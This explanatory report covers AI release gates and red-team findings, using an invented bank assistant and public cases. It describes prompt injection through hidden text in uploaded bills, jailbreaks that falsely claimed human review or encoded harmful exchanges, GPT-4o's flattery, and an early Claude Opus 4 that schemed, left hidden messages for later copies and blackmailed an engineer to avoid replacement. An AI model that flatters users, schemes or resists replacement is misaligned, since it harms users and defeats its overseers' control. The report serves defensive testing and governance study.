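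Another problem is how to combine risks. Most frameworks judge each risk separately and do not explain how many tolerable risks add up to an intolerable total, or whether one unacceptable risk should block the release. The bank can add the expected costs of leaked records and misquoted fees. But it would be wrong to offset one against the other, because more accurate fee answers do not help a customer whose address has leaked.

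Some developers use a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that the method suits a technology that changes so quickly. Engineers developed it for mature systems whose hazards they understood, and a safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has identified. A polished one might therefore create false confidence. This is a serious objection to relying on a safety case alone, but reviewers can at least see from a written argument which assumptions to challenge.

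Release gates also tend to cover only release to outside customers, although developers often use their most advanced systems internally first. Ziosi and colleagues report that little is known about how companies approve internal use. Anthropic has since included a section on its review before internal deployment in its *Risk Report* (2026), and Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports a new 14-day wait before the company uses a new model to improve later ones. A waiting period is easy to verify, but testers still need to know which results would extend it. The bank could have the same gap if it launched its call-centre assistant without a gate because only staff use it.

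### A gate for a deployer

A deployer changes its system far more often than a developer releases a new model, so it cannot hold a full review each time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem for outside audits of developers. It recommends automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly, a review after each major change or serious incident, and periodic in-depth assessments of slower-moving matters such as governance. It also recommends that an audit's conclusions list the assumptions behind them and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. This reasoning applies equally well to a deployer's approvals.

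At the bank, every change triggers automated attack tests, even a new sentence in the assistant's instructions. The tests replay every attack that has ever worked, along with variations. A leak blocks the change. Major changes also need human red teaming, because the stored set cannot include attacks that a new tool will make possible. The bank counts a change as major if it adds a tool, a data source or a group of users, or widens a permission. This makes it harder for a team under deadline pressure to call its own change minor.

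A new model version from the supplier counts as a change even though the bank has changed nothing itself. The new model may respond differently to the same hidden text, so every blocking test has to run again in full, and a tester should spend at least a day or two attacking the updated assistant by hand. If the new version also lets the assistant do something new, such as read photographs of bills, the change is major.

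OpenAI's experience suggests that small updates deserve attention too. It made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, often combining many minor adjustments that it had tested separately. Changes that look harmless individually can cause problems together, so the bank should test the assembled release. OpenAI now says there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It was describing its own chat product, and companies that rent a model can often stay on a fixed version for longer. Even then, a supplier might adjust a filter around the model without changing the version number. Running the automated tests every night would give the bank a chance to notice such a change.

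### The bank's decision

Before the final round of testing in October, the bank sets three blocking conditions for launch.

| Condition | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No leaks in 1,000 attacks typed into the chat | No leaks | Met: the chat goes live |
| No leaks in 1,000 attacks through uploaded documents | Two leaks | Failed: uploads stay off |
| No more than two wrong answers to 1,000 questions about overdraft fees | Five wrong answers | Accepted for 90 days |

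None of the typed attacks in the test caused a leak, which puts the leak rate for such attacks below about 0.3%, roughly half of what the bank can tolerate. The approval lapses if an engineer removes the output check.

The bank decided in advance that the failed condition would control only the upload feature, so the failure doesn't stop the rest of the launch. Engineers will restrict the lookup tool, and the tester will repeat all 1,000 attempts before customers can upload anything. The head of digital banking can still argue that the limit is too strict, but only at the next review of the bank's conditions.

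The bank allows exceptions for wrong fee answers because it can find and refund the customers affected. It expects 40,000 fee questions a year, or about 9,900 in 90 days. At an error rate of 0.5%, about 50 of the answers would be wrong, and putting them right would cost about £1,500. Allowing for uncertainty in the test, the cost could range from about £600 to £3,400.

The head of digital banking signs the acceptance as owner of the risk, and the chief risk officer countersigns. As safeguards, they require every fee answer to link to the official price list and staff to check a sample each week. If the assistant launches on 12 October, the acceptance expires on 10 January. From that day the assistant passes fee questions to a human unless it has passed a new test or both executives have signed again. To sign again, the executives would need a fresh estimate of the cost and an explanation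 of why the repair is late.

### Delay and box-ticking

Product teams object that gates slow them down, and they are partly right. Suppose the bank restricts its lookup tool and the true leak rate falls to 0.01%, with an expected loss of only about £500 a year. A test of 1,000 attempts would still find at least one leak about 9.5% of the time. With two changes a week, each needing to pass the full test, the gate would stop about ten releases a year over a risk well within the bank's appetite.

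Sorting changes by risk reduces that burden. If the bank runs 200 attempts for each minor change, such stops fall to about two a year. The shorter test would still catch a return to the old 3% leak rate more than 99% of the time. But it would miss a leak rate of 0.57% about a third of the time, so the bank still needs the full test for major changes, and perhaps once a month as well. The bank can also apply lighter rules to less dangerous systems. An assistant that summarises public web pages for staff, with no access to customer records, may need only the automated tests.

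Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Engineers who know the 20 wordings in the test can tune the filter to block those and little else. Reviewers may check that a form is complete without asking whether the test was any good. Brundage and colleagues list this kind of "checkbox exercise" as a danger for outside audits. Anthropic's annual third-party review has a related limit, because it covers whether the company followed its procedures but not whether the outcomes were good.

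Automation helps only if testers spend the time it saves inventing new attacks. A program can replay old attacks all night, but a manager could treat that as a reason to employ fewer testers. The bank can keep some test attacks secret from the engineers and replace those attacks regularly. It can also let an experienced tester block a release by explaining in writing a concern that no existing test covers, as OpenAI promised to do after its own tests missed a problem. This will sometimes delay a harmless release, so the chief risk officer should have to uphold or overrule each objection within a few days.

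## What happened to test results in documented releases

OpenAI promised to let testers' concerns block a launch because it had overruled such concerns in April 2025. Its account of that decision is one of the few public records that cover a test result, the release and what happened afterwards. Most of the other documented cases, which involve Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft, are less complete, and companies dispute some of them.

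### Testers' unease about GPT-4o

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, to make better use of users' feedback, stored memories and recent data. In training, the company scores a model's responses with several reward signals and makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

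The result was a behaviour failure that involved no attack. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports, including one of ChatGPT endorsing a decision to stop taking medication.

The evidence before the launch was mixed. Automated tests of behaviour generally gave good results. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and the small group with the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers who had talked to the model at length thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No pre-launch test measured flattery, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its written rules for model behaviour discouraged it.

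OpenAI considered withholding the update on the testers' judgement alone, but launched it because users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see a problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the flattering model for four or five days. OpenAI estimated that 500 million people used the product each week.

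The A/B result deserved less weight than it got. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then checked it by measuring users' approval, so flattery would have improved the result. The invented bank could make the same mistake, because an assistant that tells customers in debt that another loan sounds sensible might earn excellent ratings.

The testers' warning was also easy to outweigh because it was vague. If they had written 20 conversations in which a user announces a plan to stop taking medication, and counted how often the model approved, the people deciding on the launch would have had a specific harm to weigh against the favourable ratings. The testers may not have thought of such a test, since some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

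Refusing the launch would have been fairly easy, because the previous version was already running. OpenAI had arranged a similar fallback before GPT-4o's first launch in 2024, when it expected little time for testing. According to a company representative quoted in the Sun Journal, leaders agreed that if the evaluations found anything alarming, they would release an earlier version that the team had already tested. Agreeing on a fallback in advance makes it easier to act on a bad result, although the representative's account doesn't show that OpenAI would have used it.

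OpenAI's description of its mistake is unusually frank, but outsiders cannot confirm that the company made the changes it promised. Three months after the rollback, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check. Georgetown Law also asked who had authorised the release and what result would have stopped it.

### Meta's disputed chatbot tests

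In February 2026, a New Mexico court hearing the state's lawsuit against Meta saw an internal company report dated 6 June 2025. The report gave failure rates of 66.8%, 63.6% and 54.8% for three categories of harmful content. According to New York University's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, the state's expert witness, Damon McCoy, a professor at the university, cited Meta's own tests as showing that its chatbots produced content that violated its policies up to 67% of the time.

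Meta replied that the test results were why it had not launched the product. If so, the testing worked. But if children could already use the product, or another one with the same model and safeguards, the report describes a danger that Meta knew about and had left in place.

The disagreement is therefore about which product Meta tested. NYU's notice refers only to Meta's "AI chatbots", which could cover several products, so it doesn't establish which one was tested. Both sides could also be partly right, since Meta might have cancelled one product because of the tests while continuing to offer a similar chatbot that nobody had tested in the same way.

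A red team chooses prompts that it expects to cause trouble, so a failure rate of 66.8% does not mean that two-thirds of children's ordinary conversations went wrong. The rate is still very high. Even if only one conversation in a thousand resembled the test prompts, a service with a million conversations a day would produce several hundred failures in that time.

Meta could support its defence with a dated record that named the product, cited the June test report and documented a decision to cancel the launch. Without such a record, the report is better evidence against the company than for it.

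### Apollo's advice on an early Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025 to see how it behaved when deceiving people would help it achieve a goal. In notes quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), Apollo described the model's attempts to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden messages for later copies of itself. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version to customers or its own staff.

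These were behaviour failures, although a model that writes worms could also cause security failures. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* adds that the attempts would probably not have worked in practice. Apollo based its advice on how often the model schemed, not on a belief that this version could cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, a developer's report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards. Anthropic wrote that its staff had already seen much the same behaviour. It attributed most of the behaviour to a fault, not yet fixed in the version Apollo tested, that made the model too willing to obey harmful standing instructions. Anthropic released a later version in May 2025.

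The case shows that an outside tester could tell a developer not to release a model and have the advice published. It is weaker evidence that the advice changed anything, because Anthropic already knew about the fault and developers routinely improve early versions before launch. The same advice about a finished model a week before its release date would be a harder test of its influence.

Critics also objected that Anthropic did not have Apollo repeat its tests on the final version. Anthropic's own tests might have been enough to show that the repair worked, but readers could not compare Apollo's results before and after the repair.

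Anthropic released Opus 4 despite other worrying results. Axios describes a test in which the model read fictional emails saying that engineers planned to replace it, and on several occasions tried to blackmail one of them over an affair. Anthropic reported this in the system card. Publishing a risk lets customers judge it for themselves but does not remove it.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

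In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, explaining in the system card that the model's large increase in capabilities had led to the decision. It instead gave access to a limited group of partners as part of a programme for defending computer systems. The concern was that the model could help someone attack other people's systems even when it was working as designed.

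Some people doubted the explanation. InfoQ (2026) reports a Reddit discussion of whether the talk around Mythos was hype or marketing, in which commenters recalled that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 on safety grounds years earlier. Calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound impressive, but a general release would probably have brought in more customers. Safety and publicity could both have influenced the decision.

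The restriction also gave Anthropic time to develop an alternative. Anthropic says misuse of a model as capable as Mythos could lead to cyberattacks or dangerous weapons, so it developed its Claude Fable models, which have safeguards, to offer similar capabilities more broadly. Its published scores for Fable are normally measured with those safeguards switched on.

The link between the model's capabilities and the release decision is clearer here than in the Opus 4 case, because Anthropic kept a finished model from general release and gave its reason at the time. Still, the only evidence for that reasoning is Anthropic's own account. A bank could use the same approach on a smaller scale by allowing only a few trusted business customers to upload documents while engineers restrict the lookup tool.

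### Flaws that government testers reported

The clearest cases of companies acting on findings concern security. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described work with two government bodies that test advanced models, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites and software for a user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two new vulnerabilities in the released system. They first thought other protections would prevent an attacker from exploiting them, but then combined the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacked the agent itself. The full attack worked about half the time. It could let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the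 user on other websites the user had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

CAISI's change of mind matters for anyone who rates findings, because if the testers had filed the two vulnerabilities separately as harmless, a risk register might have shown two minor entries and no sign that they could be combined. The bank's leak also depends on a combination of two weaknesses, the hidden text and the lookup tool's permissions.

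The British institute worked with OpenAI on a different problem, whether users could get past the safeguards meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons. From May to August 2025, the two teams met roughly once a week. AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its classifiers (programs that detect prohibited content). Some reports described configuration mistakes that let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation.

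OpenAI reports that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end of the period. A universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) then required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the testers were developing it. The testers had advantages that a criminal would not have, including details of how the safeguards worked and immunity from account bans. The difficulty they still had is therefore more reassuring, but OpenAI gave no success rates from before and after the repairs, so readers cannot calculate how large the improvement was.

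Test results can lead an organisation to patch a flaw or to change the design that allowed it, and Anthropic did both. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a prompt injection attack that got past an early classifier by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the content. Anthropic patched this flaw. Testers also found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges to evade the usual detection, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

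At least one reported weakness had not been fully fixed. Testers had recently used an automated system to refine a weak attack into an effective universal jailbreak, and Anthropic wrote that it was still using the result to improve its safeguards.

Both governments have confirmed the collaboration. NIST, which houses CAISI, refers to "concrete security improvements" that followed from CAISI's work, and UK AISI welcomed the companies' accounts. Both refer readers to the companies' own posts for details, so their statements support the general claim more than the particular numbers. The ChatGPT Agent case is still the strongest evidence here that a finding led to action, because the tester is named, the flaw is specific and the repair was quick.

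CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but it found the two vulnerabilities in later probing and red-teamed the system after its release. OpenAI fixed them in a day, after launch, and did not have to delay a release, abandon a feature or disappoint users to do so. A company willing to make that kind of repair may still be reluctant to postpone a launch.

### Reports of skipped reviews

A test result cannot affect a release if the organisation bypasses the release's reviewers. Two disputed accounts describe something like this at Microsoft and OpenAI.

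Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that examined advanced models before their first release. Microsoft writes that the companies established the board's procedures in 2021 and used them for several models, including GPT-4. According to press reports, Microsoft nevertheless tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval before the model's public release. Windows Central also reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

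An earlier complaint was similar but less specific. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported at the time that Microsoft denied this. Kokotajlo was passing on what colleagues believed, which is weaker evidence than a document or an eyewitness account.

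There is better evidence that people in India were using an early version of the Bing chatbot. Fortune (2023) describes an exchange that a user named Gupta had with it months before the public launch. When he mentioned sharing screenshots, the chatbot told him he was "either delusional or paranoid". This behaviour failure resembled the conversation that later unsettled a *New York Times* journalist.

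After the journalist's conversation, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". He may have been right, but the exchange in India had already provided an example. If the people preparing the launch had known about it, they could have tested for similar exchanges.

Gupta's account does not show which model he used or what the safety board had approved. Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 does not rule out an earlier trial without the board's approval. There is therefore good evidence that a trial took place in India, but the claim that it bypassed the board remains contested.

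The second account comes from Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer. In sworn testimony shown in court in May 2026, she said chief executive Sam Altman had told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Dupré does not report what the board would have tested, or whether OpenAI released the model without the board's review.

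Murati testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman over the company's move away from its non-profit origins. The jury rejected the suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). That verdict doesn't settle whether her recollection was correct, because the case was about a different question. Testimony under oath carries more weight than an anonymous leak, but it is still one person's account of a conversation.

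If she is right, an executive could get an exemption just by saying that lawyers had agreed to it. A bank could guard against this by accepting exemptions only in writing from whoever grants them, so the chief risk officer never has to rely on a colleague's report of what the lawyers said.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A company can also hold a review and still reach a conclusion that its evidence does not fully support. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk of catastrophic harm from its models. Anthropic gave a "low" rating to the risk from misalignment, a behaviour concern in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security readers, points out that the previous rating was "very low".

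Anthropic built its argument from eight claims. It maintained that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that known misalignment would cause little expected harm, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere was very unlikely to exist undetected. It was less confident about what would happen if such misalignment did exist, describing catastrophic harm as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The argument therefore depends heavily on the tests that look for misalignment. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, and Anthropic listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

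METR, a group that evaluates advanced models, published an outside assessment of this section in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

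Agreement on the rating can hide this disagreement about the reasons. A low rating based on working safeguards could last longer than one based on the models' limited capability, which becomes harder to justify with each more capable model. The bank would face the same problem if it rated the leak "low" only because few people knew how to hide instructions in a bill.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. That is reassuring about this review, but a company with a veto can block publication of a more critical one.

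METR's assessment also came too late to influence the launch of the models in the report. The report covered models as they stood in July, and the assessment appeared in late October. It could still affect how Anthropic treated later models.

METR's reviews of another part of the reports, on the risks of AI automating research and development, show that outside scrutiny can be repeated. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR had much more access for the August report, under different terms that let Anthropic redact non-public information but let METR disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it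 plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

An early-warning threshold gives a company time to prepare before a danger becomes serious. If a model crossed one unnoticed, the company would lose some of that time, even if no harm followed. A reader could not detect this problem from a rating of "low" and would have to examine the threshold and the tests behind it.

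### What the public cases leave out

The cases reached the public by different routes, and those routes affect what they seem to show.

| Case | Type of concern | What happened | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Behaviour | OpenAI launched it, then withdrew it | OpenAI's own account, after the failure |
| Meta's chatbot tests | Behaviour | Meta says it cancelled the product | Lawsuit |
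| Early Claude Opus 4 | Behaviour | Anthropic released a later version | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Security | Anthropic limited access | Anthropic's system card |
| Government testers' reports | Security | The companies repaired many of the flaws | Company posts, supported by both governments |
| Reported GPT-4 test in India | Behaviour | The people involved dispute it | Former employee and press reports |
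| Murati's account of a safety board | Not specified | It is unclear whether the review took place | Lawsuit |
| Anthropic's August risk report | Behaviour | METR accepted the rating but found the evidence thin | Outside review that Anthropic could have vetoed |

In this set of releases, companies acted on security findings but struggled with or argued over behaviour findings. This may be because a tester can demonstrate a working attack, and an engineer can often block it without making the product less popular. A behaviour like flattery is harder to measure, and users may like it.

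But the same pattern could come from how the cases became public. Companies chose to write the posts that describe the successful security repairs, while the worst behaviour cases became public after a visible failure or through a court. A company that ignored a security finding would have little reason to announce it, and the public might never learn of it unless an attacker used the flaw.

This selection problem prevents anyone from using the cases to estimate how often companies act on findings. Let *i* be the true share of serious findings that companies ignore, *p* the chance that an ignored finding becomes public, and *q* the chance that a finding somebody acted on becomes public. The share of public cases in which the company ignored the finding is then:

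(i × p) / (i × p + (1 − i) × q)

If companies ignore 10% of findings, and 20% of the ignored findings become public through lawsuits and leaks compared with 1% of the others, about 69% of public cases will involve ignored findings. If companies instead ignore half of all findings, but publicise 10% of the findings they act on while only 1% of those they ignore come out, ignored findings will make up only about 9% of public cases, even though companies ignore findings five times as often. Nobody knows how often either kind of finding becomes public, so a longer list of cases would not show how often companies ignore findings.

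Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can prove right or wrong. She notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents in 2026. Those reports suggest that incidents can change decisions, but readers still have to rely on each company's account of how much it slowed and why.

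The cases are better evidence of how organisations come to discount test findings than of how often they do. OpenAI admits that it let good user ratings outweigh a vague warning when it released the GPT-4o update. In interviews, Chinese red teams described pressure from managers and launch dates, and OpenAI's account adds a decision that its leaders explained in public. A deployer can reasonably guard against this failure without knowing how common it is.

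Evidence from deployers is much scarcer. The nearest example comes from Microsoft, which sells access to other developers' models through its cloud service. *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Model* (Harikrishnan, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the company offered xAI's Grok 4 as a limited preview instead of a full launch, and links the decision to safety concerns. Microsoft was supplying another developer's model, so its position was closer to the bank's than OpenAI's was. But few ordinary companies can match its testing staff and bargaining power.

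Deployers have little reason to publish what they did with test results. A bank does not normally issue a system card for its customer-service assistant, and outsiders cannot see when it cancels a feature. If the bank launches despite a bad test, the public may hear about it only when customers lose money or somebody sues. The known cases therefore come mostly from a few developers under close public scrutiny, and these developers may handle findings better or worse than a typical deployer.

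A sample chosen before anyone knows the outcomes would let researchers measure how often test findings change decisions. A researcher could ask 50 deployers for every serious AI test finding from the same six months and follow each one to a decision, including the findings that changed nothing. Companies that volunteered would probably keep better records, so even this study might make deployers look more responsive than they are.

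## Repair, retesting and reliance on model suppliers

After the bank decides to keep document uploads off, its engineers still have to repair the lookup tool, and its testers have to show that the repair works. The best figures on how often companies do this come from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests and records which findings its clients fix.

### What follows a finding

About 32% of the findings in Cobalt's tests of AI applications are high-risk, compared with 12% across all its tests. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) reports that clients had fixed 38.4% of the high-risk AI findings, the lowest share for any type of system. They had fixed 77.3% of the high-risk findings in application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to exchange data. The share of high-risk AI findings fixed had risen 17 percentage points in a year, but the median time to fix one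 had also risen, from 19 days to 36.

Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years and a survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners. In the survey, 57% of senior executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for repairs, but only 15% of practitioners agreed.

The executives and practitioners did not necessarily work at the same companies, but chance cannot explain a 42-point gap. The practitioners' view also fits the test data better. Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) reports that the median organisation takes 39 days to resolve high-risk findings of all kinds, while many organisations aim for seven.

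Time to repair may give executives too favourable a picture, because it covers only repaired findings. A dashboard showing "36 days" leaves out the 62% of high-risk AI findings that are still open. Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) instead recommends the half-life, which is the time an organisation takes to fix half of its findings, counting those still open. On a simple count, high-risk AI findings have no half-life yet, because Cobalt's clients have fixed fewer than half of them.

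### How far to trust the repair figures

Cobalt profits when companies worry about untested AI. Its clients chose to be tested and probably care more about security than most companies do, so repair rates could be lower at other companies. Clients may also order tests mainly for the systems that worry them, which would raise the share of high-risk findings.

CyberCX (2026), another testing company, reports a similar pattern of severity. Half of its penetration tests of AI applications produced at least one severe finding, almost double the rate for web applications. But its announcement has no repair data, so it cannot confirm Cobalt's 38%.

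Recent findings have also had less time to be fixed, and Salivio (2026), in *Cobalt study says automated AI tests miss key flaws*, describes the 38% as the share fixed "at the time of analysis". Suppose companies fix 20% of flaws within a month and 77% within a year, whatever the type of flaw. If half of the AI findings were a month old and the rest a year old, about 49% would be fixed, even though companies repaired AI flaws as quickly as others. To bring the rate down to 38%, about two-thirds would have to be only a month old. Age could therefore explain much of the gap between AI and programming interfaces, but probably not all of it.

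The change over the year is harder to interpret. Cobalt argues that a longer repair time is a good sign, because clients fixed only the easy flaws in 2025 and have since started on harder ones that need changes to the system's design. This explanation is arithmetically possible. If clients fix 21 of 100 findings in the first year, most within a month, and another 17 in the second year, each after several months, the median repair time for all 38 is close to that of the slowest of the original 21. The median could therefore easily double without anyone having become slower.

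However, those 17 flaws might have been repaired late because nobody had time, even if they were simple to fix. The types of flaw provide some support for Cobalt's view, since prompt injection rose from 11.5% of its AI findings in 2024 to 37.6% in the 2026 data. Repair times for each type of flaw would be better evidence.

Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) calls the 19-day figure a mean, while the 2026 article calls it a median. A few very slow repairs can pull a mean far above the median, so the increase to 36 days is reliable only if Cobalt used the same measure in both years.

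### Why a language-model flaw resists repair

Engineers may find no faulty line of code to correct after a prompt injection, because the assistant's code can work as intended while the model still follows an instruction in a customer's bill. The bank also cannot retrain the model, because it only rents it.

The bank can filter the text that reaches the model, but a filter that blocks one wording may miss another. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an online pharmacy whose chatbot used a database of drug fact sheets to answer questions. A filter checked each question for signs of an attack, but Kroll's testers got past it and made the chatbot give inaccurate information about medicines.

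Inexperience also slows repairs. In CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026), Adrian Furtuna, who runs a security-testing firm, said that developers have no established patterns for fixing these flaws, and that this uncertainty delays action even when everyone accepts the severity rating. Another executive in the article blamed slow repairs on divided ownership, because an AI project can involve engineering, security, legal, procurement and business teams.

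In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, chief technology officer Gunter Ollmann attributes the low repair rate largely to faults in the models themselves, which security staff often cannot fix directly. This is only part of the explanation. A year earlier, Ollmann told SC Media (*GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting*, 2025) that many of the findings were older kinds of flaw in the surrounding application. SQL injection was the most common finding in Cobalt's AI tests in 2024, at 19.4%, and a deployer can fix it without the model supplier's help. A deployer can also limit the harm from prompt injection even when it cannot prevent it.

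### Choosing a repair

The bank has at least five ways to deal with the leaked account.

| Repair | How it works at the bank | Main cost | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a permission | The lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's records | Engineers must rewrite the tool and write rules for joint accounts | Another customer's data reaches the model by a different route |
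| Isolate data | A separate session, with no access to accounts, reads the bill and passes on only the amount, date and payee | Customers can no longer ask open questions about a document | Hidden text falsifies those three details |
| Filter | Software blocks suspicious text in bills and suspicious replies | The filter rejects some honest bills | An attacker finds a new wording |
| Require human approval | Staff check replies to uploaded documents before customers see them | Staff time and slower answers | A tired reviewer approves a bad reply |
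| Withdraw the feature | Customers cannot upload documents | Customers lose a useful service | An attacker types the instruction into the chat |

Removing the permission is the best repair. The tool would take the customer's identity from the login session and ignore any account number the model supplied. The model could still follow the hidden text, but its request would return nothing useful. This repair would close all three tickets in the register entry, provided engineers also limit the call-centre assistant to the customer whose call is open, while withdrawing uploads would close only one.

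Cobalt's testers recommended a similar repair to a financial technology company that used a language model to detect fraud. Prompt injection had revealed personal data and parts of the database's structure, and the repair included limiting the model to the data fields it needed. At another such company, a data-analysis tool refused direct requests for restricted data but disclosed it when a tester worked towards it in intermediate steps. A narrower permission would have stopped the tester whatever they asked.

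Isolation is useful when the model must read untrusted text, but strict isolation can make an assistant much less useful. The Record reports that David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed to one proposed defence whose author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

Human approval works only if an attacker cannot make the model skip it. Kroll tested a retailer's app that read customers' receipts, paid refunds automatically and sent doubtful cases to staff. The testers placed text over the image of an invoice, and the app approved the refund without manual review. Ordinary code should therefore decide which cases go to a person, for example every refund above £50. Reviews also take staff time. A bank whose customers upload 100,000 documents a year needs roughly one full-time employee to check them if each check takes a minute.

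The National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if the risk left after other measures is still unacceptable. The bank might reach that conclusion about an assistant that could transfer money based on an uploaded letter.

Behaviour failures, such as misquoting an overdraft fee, need other repairs because there is no permission to remove. The bank could let the model identify which fee the customer is asking about and have ordinary code insert the amount from the price list. The assistant could no longer invent a figure, although it could still choose the wrong fee.

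### How many attempts a retest needs

The bank's release condition is 1,000 attempts without a leak, which supports a leak rate below about 0.3%. Suppose the engineers say that their repair has brought the rate down to 0.2% or less, and want to put that figure in the risk register. The tester needs enough clean attempts that a system with a rate of 0.2% would probably have leaked at least once. For 95% confidence, the number of attempts is:

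n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.002) ≈ 1,500

Teams that are keen to close a ticket may run far fewer. The table shows how little a short retest proves.

| Attempts without a leak | Highest leak rate still plausible, at 95% confidence | Chance that an unrepaired 3% leak passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 6% | 22% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Practically zero |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | Practically zero |

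If a tester measures a 3% success rate for an attack before a repair, and the attack then fails in all 50 retest attempts, its true success rate could still be 6%. A repair that did nothing would pass this retest more than one time in five. Some of the AI flaws that companies count as fixed may have passed a retest like this.

To be likely to pass, the repaired system must also leak much less often than the rate the engineers claim. A system that leaks on exactly 0.2% of attempts would fail the 1,500-attempt test 95% of the time, and one that leaks on 0.1% would still fail 78% of the time. At 0.01%, it would pass about 86% of the time. The bank could instead plan a test that tolerates one leak, but it would have to choose that test before starting and would need about 2,370 attempts to support the same claim.

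These numbers hold only if the attempts are independent, so the tester should write many new wordings instead of repeating the 20 that the engineers have already seen. A person should write some of them during the retest, adapting to the replies. Salivio reports that in a Cobalt survey, 78% of security teams said they had seen automated scanners miss critical flaws. Cobalt has an interest in this finding because it sells human-led tests, but the finding is plausible for attacks that take several turns of conversation.

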